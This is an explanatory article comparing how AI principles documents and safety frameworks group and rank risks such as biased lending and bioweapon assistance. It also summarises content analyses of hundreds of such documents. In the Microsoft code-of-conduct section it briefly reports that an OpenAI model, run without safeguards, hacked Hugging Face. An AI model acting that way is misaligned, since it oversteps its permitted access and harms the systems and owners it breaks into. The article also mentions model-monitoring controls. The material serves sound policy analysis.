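# How corporate AI principles documents rank and bundle very different risks

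## What AI principles documents are and which risks they cover

AI principles documents are published statements of the values or aims that an organisation says will govern its work on artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups all write them. Typical headings are fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, which cover very different harms. A single list of principles can cover both the risk that a lender's model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group and the risk that a general-purpose model, the kind that powers a chatbot, helps somebody make a biological weapon.

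### A refused loan and a biological weapon

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a lending case. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that Earnest's model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that the company had failed to test its models for such an effect. The harm to each applicant is real but limited to a worse rate, or no loan and perhaps no degree. A lender can reverse some of it by dropping the variable, as Earnest agreed to do, and reconsidering the people it turned away, though they cannot recover a lost year of college. The risk is serious because an automated model repeats the same error for every applicant who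 fits the pattern, and those applicants may never learn why they were refused or charged more.

Almost all of these features are reversed for a biological weapon. A successful attack could kill very large numbers of people, most of whom would never have used the model or dealt with the company behind it, and the harm would be irreversible. The frequency is much harder to estimate. Some of the little public evidence comes from developers' own monitoring. In September 2026, the developer Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). Anthropic was judging suspicious use, so its statement doesn't show how many weapons, if any, were developed.

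The two risks also call for different tests. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders look for discrimination. Many lenders first rate each model by how directly it affects consumers. Staff then review its inputs one at a time and remove protected characteristics, such as race, and close proxies for them. For the riskiest models, they compare outcomes between groups, and if the gap is large, they look for a version that performs about as well with less disparity. Most do this by deleting one input, retraining, and trying again with the next. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one within a 1–2% margin of performance.

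The most common measure of bias is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 48% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.8. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that this ratio alone cannot separate bias from a difference in creditworthiness. They had data that auditors rarely get, the full set of risk variables a large online lending platform used and repayment records for 79,251 loans. They compared profits across groups, because loans to each group should earn about the same if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year against 8.3–8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. So the platform had priced loans favourably for Black borrowers and for men, and had overcharged women relative to their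 risk. Few people would have guessed that pattern from a principle of fairness. The audit could find it because loans leave a record, so after a few years someone can check the predictions against what borrowers repaid.

Biological misuse leaves no such record to check. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, explains that a realistic study of AI help with weapons could breach national security law or the treaties against such weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks. In the largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. They attempted a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half had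 the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. A pooled analysis across tasks put the most likely benefit at about 1.4-fold, in a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. One possible reason for the difference is that laboratory work needs manual skill that text cannot supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found a second cause, the models' frequent bad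 advice. In one task, only 29 of the 77 novices with model access had used the right materials and method, not the 56 implied by the original coding. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's null result is a poor guide to current systems. Current systems also score very high on knowledge tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's flagship, with filters off, answered about 61% of questions on a virology test correctly, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

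None of these figures is a probability of attack, and developers have had to act without one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This is a different standard of proof from that of a lender, which acts when it measures a disparity, and it leads to different spending.

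### Three kinds of document

A *principles document* states a company's values or aims. It is written mostly for outsiders (customers, lawmakers, the press), though employees sometimes hold their company to it. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) lists the most common concerns: the welfare of the public, customers and staff; bias; transparency; trust; and the reliability and safety of products. Google's original 2018 list, which it replaced in February 2025, included "Be socially beneficial" and "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". Such statements are compatible with almost any engineering practice. Schiff and colleagues describe a company as a coalition of people with competing motives, whose principles reflect both genuine concern and reputation management. They therefore resist the conclusion that companies write these documents only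 for show.

A *responsible-AI framework* describes the roles, reviews and tools with which an organisation says it carries out its principles. Its likely readers are the employees who have to follow it and the customers and auditors who want to see a process. The software company SAP proposed an ethics steering committee and an advisory panel, and IBM wrote a set of recommended actions and questions for its staff. Companies use the titles loosely and often put principles and procedures in one file, so readers have to judge from the content which kind of document it is. A bank's policy for testing its credit models serves as such a framework for one risk, even if nobody at the bank calls it that.

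A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's document on catastrophic risks from its most capable models. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, though definitions differ on how large. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. Their main audience is governments, outside evaluators and rival developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the dangers these frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

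Separate documents on severe risk can also cover harms such as discrimination in lending. METR notes that Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes illegal discriminatory outputs in its framework, and that the chipmaker NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

A *safeguard*, in any of the three, is a concrete measure against a risk, such as a test, a filter, a release condition, a security control or an audit. A value is not a safeguard, and a committee counts as one only if it makes someone carry out such a measure.

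### From Asilomar to the statute book

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced an early set of AI principles, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 23 entries under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Signatories endorsed the whole list, including principle 12, on personal privacy and control over one's data, and principle 21, on "catastrophic or existential risks".

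Many companies followed from 2018 onward, with Google among the first large ones. Schiff and colleagues counted more than 20 firms that had AI principles, guidelines or policies by 2019. The member governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also adopted common AI principles in May 2019.

Developers began voluntarily publishing separate frameworks for catastrophic risk in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, and records that IBM had instead summarised its existing practices for governing AI in general. Lawmakers have since begun to build on the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and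 a European code of practice gives similar guidance.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, has also narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact alongside misuse and loss of control. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped the first four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

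### Bundling and ranking

*Bundling* means putting risks that differ in severity, likelihood or remedy under one heading, list, score, team or budget. A company can bundle risks in one of these ways and separate them in another. For example, it can put bias and bioweapons in the same list but assign them to different departments, or publish a document on each but fund one small team to handle both.

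*Ranking* means giving some risks priority over others, either by an explicit rule or by implication, through order, space or strength of wording. The Asilomar list does both, but its wording and order conflict. Nearly all of its entries use "should", and only three use "must". Two of those three, on catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, appear near the end of the list despite their stronger wording.

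Number 21 also contains an explicit rule that planning and mitigation for risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". On the usual reading, expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that ten million people die has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 100. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has measured the probability of biological misuse, and comparing deaths with refused loans requires a judgement about how many refused loans equal one death. Most corporate lists avoid the problem by stating no rule, so whoever sets the budget decides how the risks rank.

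### From wording to enforcement

Several steps must happen before a statement on a company's website makes anyone safer from a risk. The first is the wording itself. The second is *acknowledgement*, a public statement that the risk exists or matters to the company, with or without a described response. Someone must then take responsibility for the risk, have money to spend on it, and put a safeguard in place. Finally, someone outside the company must be able to enforce that safeguard, or at least notice when it lapses.

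Progress can stop at any of these points. *Decoupling* is a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. Black and colleagues relate their work to earlier studies of discrimination and privacy law, which found that firms made a show of compliance instead of really changing their behaviour. A published principle is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard exists.

Its absence is weak evidence too. American lenders have been legally barred from discriminating for about fifty years, and they were testing their models long before anyone published AI principles. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the institution would not do its reviews without the legal risk, and most interviewees named routine inspections by regulators as the main reason for them. That pressure has weakened. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final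 Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the federal consumer-finance regulator gave up statistical tests for unintended bias under the main credit-discrimination statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may read the statute differently.

Given the lending history, the central question is whether the same organisation, facing the same risks, would have different safeguards if it grouped those risks differently. Bundling might plausibly lead to *crowding out*, a fall in effort on one risk because attention or money goes to another. It might also help, if a neglected risk gets reviewers and a budget that it would not have received alone. Comparing a bank with an AI developer cannot settle the question. The developers with separate documents on catastrophic risk also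 tend to build the most capable models and to face the new statutes, and either could explain their safeguards even if the grouping had no effect. A better test would follow one company through a change in how it groups its risks, while its models, regulators and budget stayed roughly the same.

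## How documents group and order risks

Companies and governments arrange AI risks in five common ways: they write a flat list of equal principles, group several risks under one broad heading, sort them into layers, state an order of priority, or list forbidden uses. Many documents combine two or three of these. The arrangement affects where a document places a biased loan decision and help with a biological weapon, and readers often have to guess which of the two the organisation prioritises.

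### A flat list of equal principles

Microsoft adopted its six AI principles in 2018. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists them as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company explains each in a single sentence with the verb "should". For example, AI systems "should treat all people fairly" and "should perform reliably and safely". The company gives no rule for cases where two principles conflict.

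The values in these documents sometimes conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, cites research in which making models more private made them less fair, and making them safer made them less accurate. In a simpler case, a lender that wants to compare approval rates between ethnic groups has to know its applicants' ethnicity, but a strict reading of privacy would discourage it from asking. If a document lists fairness and privacy without ranking them, whoever runs the product has to choose between them.

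Even Microsoft's list is not entirely flat. In a later policy paper, Microsoft called accountability "the bedrock for everything else". But accountability is a way of handling risks, so putting it first doesn't show whether Microsoft ranks weapons above loans. The company does some of that ranking internally, in the Responsible AI Standard, its rulebook for product teams. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the current Standard separates core requirements from those for particular scenarios, and adds safeguards for higher-risk uses.

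The Dumfries House Principles, published in December 2026, are a flat list with many contributors. King Charles III met AI leaders at a Scottish estate in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). A table in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman, 2026), an article in a Ghanaian newspaper, lists all ten headings. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" might cover biological weapons, and the heading on sharing benefits and burdens fairly might cover lending, but neither heading names the risk. Another heading, "AI is an essential engine of human progress", is a claim about the technology and sets no requirement.

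One of the ten principles separates grave matters from ordinary ones by requiring human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) paraphrases this as humans keeping responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The heading doesn't define when stakes become ultimate, which fits the drafters' purpose. The Ditchley Foundation writes in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not set out "to prescribe a regulatory system" and wanted to help people "ask the right questions" when dilemmas arise. The foundation lists the companies only as having staff who contributed, which may mean the companies themselves promised nothing, whereas LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling them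 signatories.

### One heading for unlike risks

"Safety" is often the broadest heading. In Stanford HAI's scheme, it covers people's physical and mental well-being, the environment, political systems and human rights. The example given is an industrial control system that switches to manual operation when its readings go wrong. The scheme puts misuse under "security", where the example is a school that keeps its tutoring software on protected servers. A chatbot that helps somebody grow a dangerous virus could belong under either heading, since it is a case of misuse and it endangers people's lives, but neither example would lead a reader to think of it.

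An earlier scheme has the same gap. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk, using Australia's eight AI ethics principles as common headings. It matched "reliability and safety" with unintended failures and accidents, which leaves out deliberate attacks. It placed "misuse" next to data breaches, under privacy and security, where the term may mean only the misuse of personal data.

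A broad heading such as "safety" matters because a company can honour it by working on any of the risks it covers. A team that halves the rate at which a chatbot insults its users could truthfully report progress on safety without having tested for biological risks. The team may be acting in good faith, since insults are a natural place to start because they are frequent and easy to count.

Most lists give fairness its own heading, which helps with biased lending, but that heading is also broad. The audit described earlier found that an online lender's prices favoured Black borrowers and overcharged women, so a company could fix one disparity, call its model fairer and leave the other alone.

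The materials used to assess a system do not always follow the headings of a principles document. Of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues compared, 11 stated guiding principles, but only five, including Microsoft's, organized their questions or checklists by principle.

### Layers

Stanford HAI groups 14 dimensions of responsible AI into three layers. The first layer covers what AI systems should achieve and has nine dimensions, including fairness, privacy and transparency. The second covers how organisations manage risks technically and includes security, safety and robustness. The third covers who is responsible for the outcome and how people can challenge it, and includes accountability and human oversight.

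Stanford HAI's scheme puts biased lending in its first layer, where a bank's audit of its credit-scoring model is the example for fairness, and help with weapons in its second. The three layers are goals, controls and oversight, so this order does not mean that Stanford HAI ranks loans above mass death. Managing a risk well needs all three. For biased lending, a bank needs the goal of equal treatment, a test that compares groups, and an officer who must act on the result. For biological misuse, the scheme offers controls and oversight, but none of its nine goals is that a system should not help people commit mass murder.

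The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities also uses layers, but its layers consist of people who check one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a promise to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of each model. Alignment is roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also promised to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, and to have an independent board committee review progress reports.

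Hacking is the only specific harm in Duball's account. A company could have all four layers in place whether or not it tested for biological knowledge as one of the "capabilities" it monitors. Microsoft's six principles have the opposite problem, because they state what the company values but not who checks.

### An explicit order of priority

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the team that builds the company's own language models, released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide models from 2027 onward. In the draft's central ranking, quoted in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), Microsoft promises to build something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality,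 autonomy or capability".

The draft applies the same ranking to single tasks. If a model can finish a job only by violating the code, it should leave the job unfinished. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair software, and the only available fix requires a password the agent has no permission to use. Under the code, the agent should stop, even though the software stays broken. Claims Journal links this rule to a recent case in which an OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

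A rule of this kind resolves conflicts between safety and performance. It doesn't help a manager with one team of testers decide whether to check a model for biological knowledge or for bias, because both tasks count as safety. Microsoft's draft also prohibits certain actions, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), and the headline of KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) includes weapons among them. These prohibitions do more than the priority order to distinguish the risks of weapons from those of lending.

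The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to ranking one risk against another in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. The framework mostly treats seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness, side by side, and warns that organisations will have to make trade-offs between them. But in the passage on safety, NIST reserves "the most urgent prioritization" for risks of serious injury or death. It also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks.

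On that wording, biological weapons come before loans. But NIST applies the same advice to systems that are already causing severe harm, which might include a lending model that wrongly refused a million people. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could both follow the framework and stop at very different levels of risk.

### A list of prohibited uses

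Google published its first AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The document began with seven objectives, including being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. It then listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

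A prohibition, unlike a value, holds regardless of the benefits. If a company lists "be socially beneficial" among its objectives, a manager can argue that a weapons contract does more good than harm, but that argument is irrelevant if the company has ruled out weapons. However, one of the four prohibitions on Google's list, the entry on overall harm, was a balancing test. It allowed a risky project to go ahead where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

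The ban on weapons was also narrower than it might seem. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It would not apply to a general chatbot that someone used to get advice on pathogens, because injuring people is not the chatbot's purpose. For that case, Google made a milder promise in the 2018 text, to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications".

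In February 2025 Google replaced the whole document with one organized under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google dropped the list of prohibited uses and instead promised human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. It kept the test that likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

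The revision moved weapons from the uses Google had excluded to the uses it would weigh. It changed less for unfair bias and biological misuse, the two risks followed here. Unfair bias lost its own heading, but the revision still named it as something to avoid, in a longer sentence about testing and safeguards. Google had never banned unintended help with weapons, in which a general model assists a malicious user, and Google DeepMind had covered that danger in a separate safety framework since May 2024. A reader who compared only the two principles documents would overestimate the change for biological misuse and might miss the one for bias.

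### Inferring a ranking

When an organisation doesn't say how it ranks risks, readers look for clues in each risk's position in the text, the space it gets, the verb used with it, and whether the text sets a threshold for action.

A risk's position in a list does not always reflect its severity. In July 2024 NIST added a *Generative AI Profile* to its framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order. Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first because NIST abbreviates the entry to "CBRN", which comes just before "confabulation", its word for confident false statements. Harmful bias comes sixth. In the weapons entry, NIST cited research from the time in which language models gave attackers little help beyond what a search engine provided.

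Microsoft's list puts accountability last, although it is described as the "bedrock", so readers who treat order as rank could underrate it. Accounts of the Dumfries principles differ on the order itself. The New Statesman numbers prudence second and service to people third, while the Ditchley Foundation's summary mentions service to people before prudence. Position is good evidence of importance only where the authors say they ranked the list.

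The length of an entry depends heavily on how much explanation the subject needs. Stanford HAI defines environmental sustainability in 33 words and security, the heading that includes misuse, in ten. This doesn't show that it considers carbon emissions three times as important as cyberattacks and weapons. A short entry can also mean that the organisation covers the subject elsewhere. Developers with a separate document on catastrophic risk have little reason to repeat it in their general principles, so a reader who measures only the principles would wrongly conclude that they neglect the subject.

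Verbs are more informative because drafters usually choose them with care. In 2018 Google wrote that it "will not" design or deploy weapons, that it "will seek to avoid" unjust impacts on people, and that it "will work to limit" abusive applications. Google committed to a result only on weapons; the other two phrases, like "aim to", commit a company only to making an effort, which it can do while the harm continues.

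A firm verb means little if nobody can check what follows it. In its July 2023 commitments, Microsoft (2023) stated that it "will implement robust reliability and safety practices" for its high-risk models, but "robust" could mean almost anything. Microsoft's technical documentation goes further and states that its Standard "ensures" fairness, safety and the other four principles "by design", though no company can guarantee that every system it builds will be fair. A weak verb can also mislead, because a company's lawyers have reason to soften any promise that a court might enforce, and they may be most careful about the risks that worry them most.

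A threshold seems the most reliable clue to how highly a document ranks a risk, because it commits an organisation to act at a point chosen in advance. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to keep severe risks below "pre-defined thresholds" and to assign people and sufficient resources to the work. METR found that developers' frontier safety policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short. Lists of general principles rarely include similar thresholds or conditions for bias.

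A threshold often reflects how easily people can measure a risk. US employment regulators have for decades treated an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a warning sign of discrimination. Developers have no such figure for biological misuse, so they describe a level of ability in words and argue about whether a model has reached it. Developers also usually set their own thresholds, and could set one so high that no model would reach it for years.

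LaCasse reports that the signatories of the White House commitment have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and find outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to establish controls and review committees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the same months for the outside auditors and the board reviews. These deadlines for creating decision-making bodies can look like risk thresholds, but they don't determine how dangerous a model must be before one of those bodies has to stop it.

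### Two risks in four documents

The table compares how Microsoft's principles, Google's 2018 principles, the NIST profile and the White House commitment cover the two risks. An owner is a person or body that must act, and a trigger is a condition that requires them to act.

| Document | Risk | Heading | Verb | Named owner | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's six principles (2018) | Biased lending | Fairness | "should" | None | None |
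| | Bioweapon assistance | None of its own; nearest are "reliability and safety" and "privacy and security" | "should" | None | None |
| Google's principles (2018) | Biased lending | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | "will seek to avoid" | None | None |
| | Bioweapon assistance | None of its own; nearest is the objective on making technology available for acceptable uses | "will work to limit" | None | None; the weapons ban turns on a technology's main purpose |
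| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Biased lending | Harmful bias or homogenization | Suggested actions, such as measuring results across demographic groups | Each organisation assigns one | Each organisation sets its own |
| | Bioweapon assistance | CBRN information or capabilities | Suggested actions, such as planning tests before building highly capable models | Each organisation assigns one | A plan to halt at "unacceptable" risk, with no level given |
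| White House commitment (2026), as reported | Biased lending | None | None | None | None |
| | Bioweapon assistance | None of its own; nearest is the monitoring of capabilities | A promise to adopt controls | Oversight staff and a board committee | None; the deadlines concern setting up the bodies |

The two company lists from 2018 have a heading for bias but cover biological misuse only by implication. The lists reflect the technology of their time. Researchers had already documented bias in several commercial systems, but no public chatbot could have helped someone make a virus. The headings therefore don't prove that either company cared more about biased lending than about biological misuse. Microsoft has kept its six headings even though the capabilities of its products have changed greatly since then.

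NIST's generative AI profile is the only one of the four documents that names both risks. It is voluntary, so its wording binds only organisations that adopt it. In 2023, a year before the profile was published, Microsoft promised to implement the wider NIST framework and to attest to customers that it had. A company that follows the framework still decides for itself who is responsible for a risk and when to stop.

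The White House commitment assigns responsibility most clearly but gives the least guidance on which risks to look for. Under it, a board committee could review reports on hacking every quarter and never ask about biological risks. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more specific. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), it requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assuring that they manage "systemic risk" adequately. This covers a defined class of large-scale dangers, but would probably exclude a lending model that harms one applicant at a time.

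The table also depends on judgements about where a risk belongs. Microsoft's six principles cover weapons assistance only if it counts as part of "safety", because they don't mention weapons. Google's 2018 document mentions weapons but not the misuse of a chatbot. Anyone counting how often such documents cover a risk has to settle these questions first, because different answers will produce different totals.

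## What counts of principles documents found

Since 2018, researchers have gathered dozens, and later hundreds, of AI principles documents and counted the topics they mention. In these studies, fairness, transparency and privacy are consistently very common, and catastrophic risk is rare. The percentages differ widely because each team chose its own documents and its own rules for sorting phrases into topics. Biased lending nearly always has an obvious category, but help with a biological weapon often falls in the same category as faulty products.

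### How a content analysis works

In a *content analysis*, researchers code the text of many documents against fixed categories and count the results. Nobody keeps a complete register of principles documents, so researchers must first assemble a sample. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed ethics guidelines from around the world in *Artificial Intelligence*. They began with four web pages that list such texts and found 68 candidates, of which 27 remained after they removed duplicates and ineligible documents. Further searches, including on Google, brought the total to 84.

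The next step is to write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. Jobin and colleagues drew their categories from the documents as they read. Other teams choose categories in advance and search the documents for matching words.

Coders then apply the codebook to each document. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, scored 25 topics as 0 if a document omitted them, 1 if it mentioned them in passing, and 2 if it discussed them substantively. Two people coded every document separately and then met to settle their differences, which took more than 40 hours in all. They assigned a topic only if the text stated it explicitly. For example, a statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted as "inequality", but it counted as "vulnerable populations" only if it named such a group.

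Many teams also measure how often their coders agree. Raw agreement makes coders look better than they are, because two people who guess will sometimes match. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between two coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the coders agree on 90% of documents and chance alone would produce 70%, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, reported a kappa of 0.712, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.577 to 0.847. That figure covers the screening of documents, since software did most of the later text analysis.

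A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be poor. Two coders could agree every time that a line about faulty brakes and a line about nerve gas both belong under "safety".

Finally, the team counts how many documents mention each topic. Most studies report the share that mention it at least once, so a document with one sentence on a topic counts the same as a document with a chapter on it.

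### From 27 documents to 436

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) was one of the first counts of AI principles documents. The researchers collected 27 sets of principles, ten of them from industry, and searched them for keywords under ten topics. They used software that finds words with similar meanings, so a search for "fairness" would also find "unfair".

Jobin and colleagues manually read a sample three times as large. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of 84 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), and privacy (47). People who say the world has converged on a common set of AI principles usually cite this result.

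Other researchers soon made similar counts. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Thilo Hagendorff published a smaller review the same year that mostly left out corporate policies. *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (Dotan, 2021) compared these results with those of Jobin and colleagues. The table uses Dotan's percentages for themes that roughly correspond.

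| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Safety | 71%, as "non-maleficence" | 81%, as "safety and security" | 73%, as "safety, cyber-security" |

Differences between the samples help explain the gap on privacy, 56% against 97%, which is too large to be the result of careless reading. Fjeld and colleagues chose prominent, general statements, which tend to cover all the standard topics. Jobin and colleagues also included specialised texts, such as a paper on gender inclusion and one on automated driving, whose writers had less reason to cover them all.

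Secondary accounts of Hagendorff's review differ. Dotan reports that it found privacy in 82% of 22 guidelines, while *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) gives 77% of 21 documents. The two accounts may be based on different versions of Hagendorff's paper.

Corrêa and colleagues thought earlier samples were too small, so they reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. They identified at least 17 principles and judged most of the documents superficial and generic about practical application. In the same year, Gornet and colleagues compiled a larger collection, MapAIE. They screened 730 candidates and kept the 436 that were accessible, in English, about AI ethics, and prescriptive, meaning that they contained recommendations for how AI ought to be.

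The studies' samples overlap heavily, so the later studies are not independent checks on the earlier ones, and any agreement on the leading themes comes partly from counting the same documents. Corrêa and colleagues started from two existing collections, one of which came out of work by Zeng and colleagues. Gornet and colleagues included only documents that an earlier review or repository had already listed, and their sample contains nearly nine-tenths of the documents Jobin and colleagues used.

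### Differences between types of author

Schiff and colleagues looked for differences that a search for consensus might miss. They studied 112 documents from 25 countries: 54 from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector, and 32 from non-governmental organisations, a category that included universities. The five leading topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability, and all three groups treated them as important.

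Beyond those topics, company documents covered less. They mentioned 12 of the 25 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for government documents and 15.5 for those from non-governmental organisations. Their average depth score across all topics was also lower, at 0.76 compared with 1.02 for each of the other groups. Most of that gap comes from the topics companies left out. When Schiff and colleagues excluded those, the three groups scored between about 1.5 and 1.63.

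Length may explain some of the difference in coverage. The average company document was 14 pages long, compared with 39 for governments and 46 for non-governmental organisations. But companies choose how much to publish, and Schiff and colleagues found that they favoured problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as biased algorithms and a lack of transparency. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, and non-governmental organisations more about accountability, misinformation and hostile use.

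Biased lending fits the companies' pattern well, because a lender can test a model and change its inputs. But Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector authors used "discrimination" significantly less often than "fairness" or "bias". Lending law uses the term "discrimination", and a company might prefer a word that no court has defined. Counting "fairness" as one theme would not show this difference in wording.

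Another review, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), reports that industry principles completely left out the coming shock to the labour market, the regulation of AI, and environmental sustainability. Schiff and colleagues, however, found some companies that expressed concern about unemployment, so the labour-market omission holds for the review's sample but not for every company. Both studies still suggest that companies write least about problems they cannot fix within a product or do not want others to fix.

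### Where catastrophic risk appears

None of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found is specifically about catastrophe, but Schiff and colleagues gave "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential threats" its own category. AGI means, roughly, an AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and an existential threat is one to humanity's survival. This category was among the six topics that received the least attention, along with cultural sensitivity and relationships between humans and robots. In most of the documents that mentioned it, the authors argued that the danger was uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority, so a count of mentions would overstate concern about it.

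Gornet and colleagues found that 48% of documents in the MapAIE collection used a term for fairness or bias, 7% used "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", and 5% used both. Based on these rounded figures, about seven in ten documents that mention AGI, the more speculative risk, also mention the more familiar risk of unfairness or bias. Only about one in ten documents that mention fairness or bias also mention AGI.

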